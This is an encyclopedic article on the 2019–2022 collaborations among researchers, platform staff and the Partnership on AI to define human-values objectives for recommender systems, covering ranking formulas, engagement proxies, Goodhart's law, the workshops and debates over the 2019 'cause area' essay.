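# Joint Projects to Define Human-Values Objectives for Recommender Systems, 2019–2022

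## How recommender systems choose, and the researchers who wanted to change their goals

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without an explicit query. Recommender systems choose what appears on YouTube's home page, in the feeds of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), in Spotify's playlists and among the suggestions in online shops. Most of them rank highest the items the person seems most likely to click, comment on, share or keep watching. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values), algorithmic fairness, media studies and psychology worked with platform staff and civil society groups on what these systems should maximize instead.

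Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, a system of the mid-1990s for the Usenet discussion forums, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early systems used star ratings. But few people would rate every post they read or film they watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of a workshop it organized in 2020. So designers turned to behavior they could record without asking for ratings, such as clicks on headlines and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using people's click histories to choose stories for them.

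### From billions of items to one screen

The large platforms keep their algorithms private, but enough is known to show that they share a common design. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes four stages in this design, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for lower ranking later. Moderation usually treats all users alike, while the later stages are personalized.

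Candidate generation then cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand. This step has to use little computation, so its selection is rough. On a service where people follow accounts, the candidates may simply be new posts from those accounts, plus some good older ones the person has not seen. On other services, engineers often train a small model to imitate the large ranking model.

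In the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate and sorts the candidates by score. Because it scores every item separately, the top ten may all concern the same political story. Re-ranking corrects for this by comparing items with one another. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos may appear close together. The result is the slate, the set of items that the person sees together.

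This description remains accurate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four stages. In the code that X released in 2026, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) makes the predictions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

### The ranking score

For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate the probability that this person will click, comment, share and so on if the item appears. Engineers train these models on past behaviour and judge them by how accurately they predict. A formula, which some platforms call the value model, then combines the estimates. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

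$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\Pr(\text{click}) + w_{\text{comment}}\Pr(\text{comment}) + \dots$$

Suppose two posts compete for the top of someone's feed.

| | Click probability | Comment probability | Score on clicks alone | Score with click = 1, comment = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Post A ranks first if only clicks count. If a comment counts ten times as much as a click, post B ranks first, with a score of 0.75 to post A's 0.50. Post B leads whenever a comment is worth more than 3.75 clicks. The predictions are identical in both cases, and more accurate ones would not settle whether a comment is worth three clicks or ten. Somebody at the company has to decide that by judging what is valuable.

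Outsiders can now see some of these judgements. In 2023 Twitter became the first major social platform to release its engagement formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a documentation file in the release valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets. If the file matched the running system, a 1% chance of a reply counted as much as a 54% chance of a like. When X published its working weights in August 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian technology site, that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it.

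A weight can be negative, as when someone asks to see fewer posts of a certain kind, and it can differ from user to user. Teams also revise weights when the interface changes. If designers enlarge the like button, people press it more readily, so each like is weaker evidence that they valued the post. At some companies, people choose a single overriding metric, such as retention (how many users keep coming back), and let an algorithm search for the weights that most improve it. This spares the staff from arguing over how much comments and clicks should count.

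Real formulas also contain terms that do not predict behaviour. Thorburn and colleagues mention penalties for items that are probably low-quality news or ad-farm content, and conclude that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. The dispute of 2019 to 2022 was therefore over how much else should go into the score and who should decide.

### Engagement and clickbait

Media businesses use the word "engagement" loosely. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by 21 authors, defined it more narrowly as a set of user behaviours that arise in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or other stakeholders. Stakeholders are all the people the system affects, including those who make the content and those who never use the platform. Engagement in this sense is evidence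 of value, but it can be misleading. The definition excludes survey answers and the labels that paid raters attach to items, because neither arises in normal use.

Partnership on AI found that the reliance on engagement has a more general cause than advertising. Nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, whether advertisers, subscribers or donors pay for it, and engagement dominates recommendation even at public-interest organizations such as the BBC. Behavioural data are also more plentiful than surveys or human labels by many orders of magnitude, because people do not come to a platform to fill in forms and raters cost money. Even an operator who wanted to maximize something else would have trouble finding enough data.

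Clickbait is the standard example of how engagement can differ from value. Early recommenders often showed people the items they were most likely to click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the articles delivered. A click reflected the reader's interest at that moment, but not their disappointment a few seconds later. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers responded with signals that are harder to game. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the list. Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it.

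These repairs worked up to a point but created new problems. Moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase compulsive use, which is harder to measure. Fighting clickbait seems to have done less commercial harm than one might fear. In Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Jonathan Stray, who then worked there, cites a book in which John Doerr reports that YouTube's engagement dropped when it penalized clickbait, then recovered within months. Doerr was an early investor in Google, YouTube's owner, so his account may favor the company.

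Replies can mislead in much the same way as clicks. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism, then scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same scale. X's algorithmic "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to how X weights engagement. People like posts far more often than they reply, but X's formula gives a reply much more weight, and people often reply to posts they object to. An earlier audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive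 content on social media* (2025), similarly found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

### From a value to a number

Every recommender team has to operationalize concepts, which means turning abstract ideas into things people can measure repeatedly. Early news recommenders operationalized "valuable to the user" as "the user clicked on the headline", which contributed to clickbait. Some concepts are easy to operationalize, such as timeliness, which a team can define by counting posts from the last day as most timely and older ones as progressively less so. Hate speech is much harder, because people disagree about where it begins and every definition has side effects.

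Social scientists judge a measurement by its reliability (whether repeating it gives the same result) and its validity (whether it captures what they meant to measure). A click count is extremely reliable, but its weakness is validity, which collecting more clicks does not improve.

Most metrics are proxies for something nobody can measure directly, and a proxy can be off by different amounts for different people. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the time a user spends on a page. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats dwell time as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

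Using a proxy as a target makes matters worse, because a measure tends to lose its meaning once it becomes a target. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law. When test scores decide which pupils move up, for example, teachers teach to the test, and a high score no longer shows what it used to. Similarly, when clicks bring an audience on a platform, the people who make the content write to get clicks.

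The gap can widen even if nobody is gaming the system. A ranking system picks the highest-scoring items from an enormous pool. Some items score high because they are good, and others because the proxy overrates them. The top scorers will include a disproportionate number of overrated items, and this matters more the harder the system optimizes.

X was apparently still working on the problem in December 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, who reads each release of the company's public code, reported finding labels for posts that push people to reply and a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies. He could not confirm that the rule was in force because one switch is missing from the public code. He also found that X had changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight on a like was 0.708.

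### The people who took up the question

Alignment researchers recognized the problem because they already studied how to specify an objective that nobody can write down in full. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The person who sent it would be horrified if it killed somebody on the way, but the instruction doesn't rule that out. Value alignment is the task of making a system behave in accordance with the values of the people it acts for. Most of this research concerned future, highly capable machines. In his post for Partnership on AI, Stray proposed the term "narrow alignment" for the same task in systems already in use. He expected it to be much easier, since people can watch how a deployed recommender behaves and change its objective when it goes wrong.

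Fairness researchers asked who gains and who loses from recommendations. A system that recommends job openings can discriminate if nobody checks how it distributes them across legally protected groups. Even a music service distributes something scarce, because artists compete for listeners' attention. These researchers insisted that a recommender serves several parties whose interests conflict. Some of those parties are not users. For example, driving directions that suit the driver can fill a quiet street with traffic, which affects the people who live there.

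Media scholars were concerned about public debate. A news recommender does part of an editor's job, and many of them argued that its designers take on an editor's responsibility too. They had detailed views on the purpose of a varied news diet, which differed according to the theory of democracy behind them. Psychologists were interested in how feeds affect their users. They brought well-tested questionnaires, some of which measure little more than how satisfied a person is with life as a whole. The companies also had "integrity" teams that found and limited content that broke the rules.

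These groups used different words for overlapping concerns. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues did not try to reconcile the frameworks and treated them all as being about values, in the sense of "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The groups could share a practical question, "what should it optimize?", because a ranking system cannot run without an answer. A list of harms does not provide that answer, since the ranking stage also has to score acceptable items. A rule against false news, for example, does not help decide which of a thousand true stories goes first.

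Each group could also contribute its own expertise to the question. A psychologist's survey item can become part of the score once a model learns to predict how each user would answer it. A rule about exposure for lesser-known artists can be applied in re-ranking, and human raters can label articles using instructions based on a media scholar's idea of diversity. Alignment researchers could explain what tends to go wrong when a system optimizes too narrowly for any of these goals. Platform engineers already worked to improve metrics, so they did not need persuading that the choice of metric mattered.

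Some people will reject the premise that a recommender should maximize a number. Stray acknowledged in his post that many people are troubled by companies using metrics to manage users' subjective experience. He answered that optimization is already happening on a vast scale, and that keeping the present targets is also a choice with consequences. This seems right as an argument against doing nothing, but it has less force against people who would prefer less optimization, for instance through chronological feeds. The objective is also only one influence on what social media does to people. Other influences include what people post and share, which buttons the interface offers and what users look for, none of which a ranking formula decides.

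## The meetings and joint papers of 2019 to 2022

In 2019, alignment researchers, media scholars and fairness researchers each had their own meetings and papers. Over the next three years, members of these groups came together to write the 2022 synthesis. They connected largely through the Partnership on AI and through Jonathan Stray, who worked there and later at Berkeley.

### Three separate starts

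On 7 May 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people deciding where their money or labour would do the most good. They argued that aligning recommenders with users' values was one of the best causes available, partly because the lessons would carry over to more powerful AI. They guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on the problem full-time. They thought a field of 10 to 30 researchers might, in three to five years, get companies to invest heavily three years sooner than they otherwise would. In October 2021, after a reader's comment, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak.

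Media scholars worried instead that personalized news might narrow what citizens read. From 24 to 29 November 2019, 22 researchers from communication studies, computer science, law and political science met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The centre's *Diversity, Fairness, and Data-Driven Personalization in (News) Recommender System* lists the organizers as Abraham Bernstein (Zurich), Claes de Vreese and Natali Helberger (Amsterdam), Wolfgang Schulz (Hamburg) and Katharina Zweig (Kaiserslautern). Participants had five minutes each to introduce their research, and eight short talks then set out a common vocabulary. The participants split into groups on topics such as governance and the relation between fairness and diversity, and finally drafted a manifesto together.

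Everyone on the participant list worked at a university or research institute, and none at a platform. Sixteen months later, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues published the manifesto, *Diversity in News Recommendation* (2021), in which they asked for a safe harbour for academics who do research with industry data. The absence of platform employees from the meeting may help explain that request. Helberger and another participant, Sanne Vrijenhoek, co-wrote the 2022 synthesis with platform employees.

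Fairness researchers already had FAccTRec, a workshop on responsible recommendation that began in 2017 at RecSys, an academic conference on recommender systems. It was not held in 2019 and returned online on 26 September 2020 (Ekstrand, Schwab and colleagues, 2020, *3rd FAccTRec Workshop*). Unlike the Partnership's workshop, held the same month, FAccTRec used the usual academic process of paper submission and review. The organizers accepted 13 of 16 submissions in 2020 and 11 of 14 in 2021 (FAccTRec, 2021). Industry had some part in it, and Luca Belli of Twitter joined the 2021 panel on the future of the series. Michael Ekstrand, then at Boise State University, co-organized the 2020 and 2021 workshops and later co-wrote the synthesis.

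### The Partnership on AI and its funders

The Partnership on AI gave people from these fields a place to meet platform staff. It is a non-profit that had roughly 100 members by 2022, including companies, universities, media organizations and civil society groups. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, AI researchers from Apple, Amazon, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft led its creation in late 2016, and six directors from non-profit organizations joined the board in 2017. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported at the launch that the founding companies had pledged an undisclosed sum over several years to a "fiercely independent" organization.

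Philanthropic institutions also contribute. An older version of the Partnership on AI's funding page names the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Sloan foundations, Luminate Group and Pivotal Ventures. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* lists several safeguards against corporate influence. Companies give their main contributions as general operating support, so they cannot earmark them for particular projects. The board must have as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what a project concludes.

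These rules make it hard for a funder to buy a finding, but the Partnership still depends on its corporate members. Each for-profit member makes an annual contribution, which it can presumably stop by leaving, and a workshop on how platforms work needs people from platforms to attend. Stray's April 2020 post on the Partnership's website carried a notice that Facebook and Google, both of which he discussed, were funding members. He nevertheless criticized Facebook for publishing no evaluation of a major change to its News Feed.

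Access Now, a digital rights organization, had a different complaint when it resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020, a few weeks after the recommender workshop and about a year after joining. In its resignation letter, it described an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. The letter does not mention recommenders, and part of the disagreement concerned facial recognition, which Access Now wanted banned. But the complaint also applies to the recommender work, because the Partnership could publish whatever its staff concluded but no company had to act on it.

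### From metrics in general to recommenders

Stray's post, dated 15 April 2020, described a project called "What Are You Optimizing For?". The Partnership on AI aimed to document the metrics that AI designers and operators were using, support people who wanted better ones, and eventually make human-centred metrics a standard part of AI practice. Recommenders were only one of several examples at this stage. Stray also discussed how a gig-work platform could distribute jobs to smooth workers' incomes from week to week, and how an online shop could feature products with a small carbon footprint more prominently.

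By July the project had produced *What are you optimizing for?*, a paper about recommenders alone. Stray wrote it with his Partnership colleague Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley's computer science department and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell founded the Center, an alignment research group at Berkeley. The three contributed the paper to a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held online that year.

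The workshop was about participation. Its organizers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues, objected in *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* (2020) that designers have far more power over a system than the people it affects, and that work on algorithmic fairness often gives designers even more. The audience suited Stray and colleagues, who complained that recommender teams tackled problems one at a time and seldom involved users. The venue was modest, with a four-page limit on contributions and no published proceedings. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds AI safety research, helped pay for the workshop.

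### The workshop of September 2020

In September 2020 the Partnership on AI brought together 40 people for a workshop on recommender-driven media. They were researchers from several disciplines, product managers from platforms, policy experts, journalists and civil society representatives. The workshop report gives their occupations but not their names, so readers cannot tell from it which platforms took part. Partnership on AI's index page *Content Targeting and Ranking* lists Stray as the report's author and 21 January 2021 as its date.

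The workshop covered how recommenders choose content today, what their goal should be if not engagement, and which emerging technical methods could help achieve that goal. The question of goals was the hardest. Rachel Thomas, who directed the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco, showed in her talk how much the qualities people care about differ from the clicks, likes and locations that a system records. Participants also filled in a well-being questionnaire to see how such measures work.

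Journalism offers a good example of the difficulty. The News Quality Initiative had been asking panels of journalists and technologists to define goals for selecting news. Its panel on local journalism looked at the top five stories in feeds for particular places and found that in the Des Moines feed, 85 of 100 such stories came from just four outlets. The panel called for more variety but, despite its members' professional experience, did not say how many outlets would be enough. Designers of a ranking system need that number or an equivalent rule.

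One of the report's five recommendations was to build better controls. Participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two percent of their users adjusted any control. This might be because the existing controls were poor, since it is hard to know what pressing "see less often" on Twitter or "hide post" on Facebook will do. Better controls could let people change the mix of topics, or how much the system's estimates of a source's credibility affect the ranking. The interface could show which items would appear or disappear as the user moved the control. But even a tenfold increase in use would leave at least 80% of users with the default settings, so the defaults would still need some goal besides engagement.

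Setting better defaults requires data about what users think, and two of the recommendations concern how to get it. The Partnership wanted standardized survey questions, so that people could compare recommenders. It also wanted platforms to pay some users to answer questions regularly, perhaps one a day. Voluntary surveys get too few answers, some kinds of people answer more than others, and occasional replies do not show how someone's opinion develops as the feed changes. Daily answers might be enough for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which ones lead to better results, in this case more positive survey answers. This seems to be the most ambitious of the five ideas and the most exposed to Goodhart's law, because a system could find ways to improve people's answers without improving what the question was meant to measure.

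Another recommendation was to rank whole feeds rather than individual items. Re-ranking rules already keep feeds from getting too repetitive, but a system that learns only from reactions to single posts cannot learn what makes a good mixture. The proposed system would score whole sets of items against one another. Hadfield-Menell drew the report's illustration of the idea.

Finally, the Partnership proposed encouraging outside organizations to make their own feeds. Someone who trusts the BBC might use a BBC ranking algorithm on another company's platform, or at least the settings the BBC recommends. A doctor might create a feed for health information. This would help with the problem of unused controls, because a person would have to make one choice instead of dozens. Also, no single team would have to find an objective that suited everybody.

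The recommendations are about finding out what people want, ranking on that basis, and letting more people choose. None of them specifies an objective to replace engagement, so the workshop's own question about goals was left mostly open. The 40 participants had very different concerns, and this was probably as much as they could agree on. It was more useful than a vague compromise on "quality" would have been.

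### What each field put on the reading list

The participants also contributed to a shared reading list, which the Partnership called the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment. Its eleven headings roughly show what each field added. The first heading covers alignment research and includes the three-author paper of 2020 and Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Another alignment heading, for algorithms, includes Hadfield-Menell's work on inferring a designer's true objective from the imperfect one the designer wrote down. It also includes a paper by Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt, who used Twitter's "see less often" control to estimate how strongly other actions, such as retweets, indicate that a user values something.

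Most of the work under the "Values" heading comes from philosophy and political theory, including Helberger's work on news recommenders and democracy. Fairness researchers contributed studies of music recommendation at Spotify and of a Google recommender, and a link to that year's FAccTRec. The heading on design includes user studies of controls. In one of these, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people appreciate controls even when the controls do nothing. This result is awkward for the Partnership's own recommendation, and it means a platform cannot show that a control works by asking users whether they like having it.

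The remaining headings cover audits, participatory design, polarization, well-being, policy and metrics. There is considerable doubt in the entries about how much recommenders are to blame. The economist Levi Boxell and colleagues report that American polarization had recently grown most in the groups least likely to use the internet, and Axel Bruns considers the evidence for filter bubbles poor. By contrast, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found slightly higher well-being and slightly lower polarization. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi criticize participatory design, pointing out that people who lack information, or cannot afford the "best" option, may gain little from being asked what they prefer.

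### Two names missing from the 2020 paper

In July 2021 *What are you optimizing for?* appeared again, now with five authors, including Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, who had written the 2019 forum essay and were newly added. Instead of listing an institution for Vendrov and Nixon, Stray and colleagues used a footnote to explain that the pair's employer had decided to keep their names off the earlier versions.

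The footnote does not name the employer or give a reason, so it does not show that the employer disliked the argument. A routine rule about publications could have had the same effect. But for a year readers did not know who two of the paper's five authors were, and the corrected version still omits where they worked. Readers would want that information because the field depends on cooperation between companies and their critics. The episode is also a more direct example of an employer controlling what the public learned than anything in the Partnership's funding rules.

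The two texts are otherwise almost the same, with the same abstract, case studies and four directions for research: measures of alignment, participation by stakeholders, systems that learn values through interaction, and judgements that people make after reflection. The 2021 version adds a sentence saying that many problems with recommenders are less serious when users make more of the decisions or express their intent more clearly, as on search engines and shopping sites. One passage in the 2020 text already resembles the 2019 essay. Vendrov and Nixon had suggested sending users a monthly summary of how they spent their time and letting them specify how they wanted to divide it. The three-author paper suggested showing people a summary of their past month and asking how happy they were with it.

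Although people cite the agenda as a 2021 paper, it was essentially complete before the September 2020 workshop, which explains a difference between it and the workshop report. The report recommended more and better surveys, and paying the people who answer them. The agenda proposed looking beyond surveys to new kinds of continuing interaction between users and systems, and that sentence remained in the 2021 version. Partnership staff thus backed both approaches, which are compatible, but the workshop's was closer to what platforms already did.

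### From a second workshop to 21 authors

On 10 November 2021 the Partnership published the post *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement*, by Claire Leibowicz, Connie Moon Sehat, Adriana Stephan and Stray. In the rest of the title they added that people must know what they want instead, a question the September 2020 workshop had left open. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues cite this post as their source on another Partnership workshop, where about 40 people discussed a draft list of values in small groups. They do not date the workshop, but it was probably held in 2021, because the draft drew on an engineering standard from that year.

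The list became part of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which 21 authors released as a preprint in July 2022. By then Stray had moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Hadfield-Menell to MIT. Only those two signed both this paper and the 2021 agenda. The Center announced the paper as a collaboration between industry, academia and civil society led by Stray, and did not mention holding any meeting itself. Its role in these projects seems to have been employing two of the main participants, while the Partnership organized the workshops.

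Stray and colleagues revised the paper for *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, which published it on 5 June 2024. By then Chloe Bakalar of Meta had joined them, and three others had changed jobs. The table counts authors by the affiliation given in each version.

| Type of institution | Preprint, July 2022 | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9 | 9 |
| Technology companies | 6 (Meta 3, Spotify 2, Google 1) | 8 (Meta 4, Spotify 2, Google 1, Adobe 1) |
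| BBC | 2 | 2 |
| Non-profits | 4 (Partnership on AI 2, Hacks/Hackers 1, New America 1) | 3 (Partnership on AI 2, Hacks/Hackers 1) |
| **All authors** | **21** | **22** |

The university authors were Stray at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Ekstrand at Boise State (later at Drexel), Helberger and Vrijenhoek at Amsterdam, Amy Zhang and Tanushree Mitra at the University of Washington, and Sara Johansen and Nina Vasan of Stanford's psychiatry department. Psychiatrists, media lawyers and computer scientists had joined a project that began with the 2020 paper by two Partnership employees and an alignment researcher. All of the institutions were American except the BBC and the University of Amsterdam, although several of the companies operate worldwide.

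Company authors brought knowledge that outsiders lack. In the journal version, Stray and colleagues say that their account of how organizations build values into recommenders rests on public reports and their own experience at several platforms. Readers cannot check the part drawn from experience, but they would not have it without those authors. The arrangement also has a weakness, because the synthesis discusses how governments might regulate recommenders, and between a quarter and a third of the people who signed the preprint worked for companies that such rules would cover.

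Spandana Singh also moved from studying the companies to working for one. She signed the preprint as an analyst at New America, a think tank where she had written a report on how platforms use recommendation and how public policy should respond. By the time of the journal version, she worked at Meta.

People had asked the authors why they wrote about "values" rather than harms, and they also defended that choice in the preprint's introduction. They left this defence out of the journal version's introduction and instead organized the paper around three practical questions: which values matter most for recommenders, what process a company could use to build them in, and which software designs would support them.

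## Treating recommendation as a problem of value alignment

In value alignment, a system's principal is the person or organization it acts for. In their 2021 agenda, Stray and colleagues define recommender alignment as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. A robot that fetches coffee has one principal, while a recommender under this definition serves at least three parties, and the definition leaves open what to do when they disagree.

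Designers used to describe their goal as relevance, meaning that each user should get items that suit them. A system can do this very well and still cause harm. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues consider a person with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos. The videos are relevant because the person asked for them, but suppose the system can infer the disorder and research indicates that such videos make it worse. A designer who aims only at relevance doesn't have to consider whether the operator may override the request, or even has a duty to. Stray and colleagues raise this question but leave it open.

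Recommender alignment also differs from content moderation because it concerns which items to recommend from those that moderators leave up. Two platforms with identical rules against hate speech could still treat their users very differently.

### Whose values count

The 2019 forum essay used a narrower definition. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to align better with users' values, and they described three kinds of improvement. A system could optimize for what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. It could take less effort to supervise, since almost nobody uses detailed settings. It could also be less likely to seriously harm someone, for instance by showing them traumatizing material.

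Restricting the question to users makes it more manageable, but it still involves other people because users have preferences about what others see. Someone who flags a post as misinformation, for example, usually wants it hidden from everyone. Individual and social interests can also diverge without anybody behaving badly, since each user may want entertainment tonight even though society may need its members to be informed.

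In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which accounts for its effects on everyone else. If a company wants watch time and its feed maximizes watch time, the feed is already directly aligned. One commenter on the 2019 essay argued that the algorithms do what their creators intended and that the problem is political, not technical.

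Companies often use watch time or clicks as a stand-in for something else they want, such as customers who stay. Clickbait was bad for readers and, in the long run, probably bad for the platforms too. Better measurement can help in cases like this, where the parties' interests mostly coincide. Where their interests conflict, a better metric will only make it clearer who loses, and someone will still have to give way.

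### Weak measures and weak evidence

Vendrov and Nixon based their case for working on recommenders on four premises: recommenders optimize measures only weakly tied to what users care about; so many people use them that small losses add up; the technical problems overlap with those of aligning much more capable AI; and extra effort would bring a solution sooner. All four met objections, many from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field.

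They blamed the pursuit of clicks, time spent and daily active users for "extremely addictive" software that damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalized people politically. In a comment under the essay, Shah went through the four sources they linked for these claims. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. One seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones and cognitive capacity, and he saw no reason to blame recommenders for an effect that might just as easily come from email. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

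Vendrov conceded the point, replying that he had come to the same view over the previous year and should have marked the uncertainty more clearly. In their October 2021 correction, he and Nixon maintained that their main argument did not strongly depend on these harms.

The essay's first premise, that clicks are an imperfect measure of value, was right. Clickbait is enough to show this, whether or not recommender systems have radicalized anyone, and Milli and colleagues' later audit of Twitter supports it much better than anything the essay linked. How much value is lost is a separate question, and the essay's next premise depends on the answer.

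An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a more basic question, which was how anyone would measure whether a recommender was aligned. The engineer argued that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so in that sense the systems were already aligned. Another commenter doubted this, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led the commenter to watch more than intended. That commenter proposed a minimal test of whether users are better off with the recommendations than without them.

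The engineer also pointed out that Netflix makes its money from subscriptions, not viewing, so if people pay for what they want, the company already has a reason to provide it. People may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear what they really wanted.

This is a good objection to the view that advertising is the whole problem, but a subscription is a very coarse signal. A customer makes one decision a month about an entire service, perhaps because of a single series or out of habit, and an engineer can't tell from that decision which film to put first tonight. So subscription services fall back on engagement too, as Partnership on AI found. Retention is also a flawed target, because people keep paying for some habits they would like to break. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative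 AI*, a paper by Google researchers, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that optimizing for retention often fails to address risks such as addiction and can make them worse.

### A million life-years

To estimate the scale of the problem, Vendrov and Nixon added up the time people spent on three services. Facebook users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. They rounded the total to 2.4 billion, while acknowledging that recommenders do not drive all of this time. Dividing by the 24 hours in a day gives the number of people using the services at an average moment, which is also the number of person-years of use in each calendar year:

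$$\frac{2.4\times10^{9}\ \text{hours per day}}{24\ \text{hours per day}} = 10^{8}\ \text{person-years per year}$$

They then assumed that time on current recommenders was 1% worse, in experienced well-being, than time on aligned ones would be:

$$10^{8}\times 0.01 = 10^{6}\ \text{quality-adjusted life years lost per year}$$

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments. One otherwise enthusiastic commenter found it hard to compare QALYs from better articles with QALYs from not having malaria.

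Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1% loss of well-being, for which Vendrov and Nixon gave no source, though they called it conservative. The hours could be off by half without changing the result much. They wrote that the true loss could easily be two orders of magnitude higher or lower, which means anything from 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. They also gave about a 30% chance that their whole model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", referring to the priority scores he calculated at the end.

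Shah objected that even this range might be too optimistic, because it includes only gains. A huge user base multiplies the effects of bad changes as much as good ones, and without a clear problem to fix, nobody can be confident which they are making. Vendrov answered that some changes would be hugely positive in most circumstances, whether or not recommenders were causing any particular harm. His examples were letting users give instructions in ordinary language, giving researchers access to the systems' internals, and optimizing for what users judge on reflection to have been worthwhile.

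Shah then described how each could go wrong. People might use the language interface to search for evidence that their political opponents are terrible, never look for the opposite, and end up more polarized. Researchers with access to the internals might find gender biases, and the bad press might force the company to scrap its recommender and leave users with nothing. Reflective judgements could mislead, for instance if people disowned all their "mindless fun".

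Shah considers armchair theories about complicated questions, including these stories, only slightly better than "a monkey throwing darts". But the stories serve his purpose, because Vendrov's optimism was also armchair reasoning. Platforms could first test changes on a small share of users, as they routinely do. However, these tests show whether a change helps or harms only for outcomes that somebody measures, which raises the Netflix engineer's question again.

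### Would extra effort have helped?

Vendrov and Nixon considered three possible reasons why companies had not built aligned recommenders, if these would be so much better for users. Such systems might not be worth much money, they might be extremely hard to build, or the solution might be a public good that every company would rather let someone else fund. They favoured a combination of the last two. Their precedent was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. Google had neither invented nor funded it, but invested heavily once it worked.

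In their best case, a single paper or prototype that took one to three person-years would bring widespread adoption five years closer. In their worst case, the companies were already spending enough and any further money would be wasted. They thought that about 100 more people could probably solve a large part, perhaps all, of the problem within a few years.

Shah saw no reason to expect such an easy solution, especially since many of the supposed problems seemed to be older than recommenders. He also asked why altruists should do better than company staff unless the companies had the wrong incentives. Another commenter suspected that they did, and that the main obstacle was getting the people in charge to act in the interests of those they served.

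Vendrov believed that progress was limited more by research than by incentives. He cited Twitter's call for research into the health of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. He thought most companies would start optimizing for a robust and well-validated measure of alignment even if that somewhat reduced short-term growth or revenue. But in the same reply, he attributed Facebook's lack of a switch for turning off inflammatory political news to what sounds like an incentive problem. Because 99% of users never touch such switches, adding one wouldn't move any metric the company tracked, so no engineer or manager had an incentive to do it. He added that users might not trust the switch, for fear of missing an important story or a close friend's post, and research could help with that.

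His prediction about companies remains untested because nobody has produced the measure. In November 2026, Denton and colleagues still described measuring and optimizing recommenders for long-term human well-being as an open challenge. The estimate of "within a few years" now looks much too hopeful, although Vendrov and Nixon made it conditional on the effort doubling.

### Practice for more capable AI

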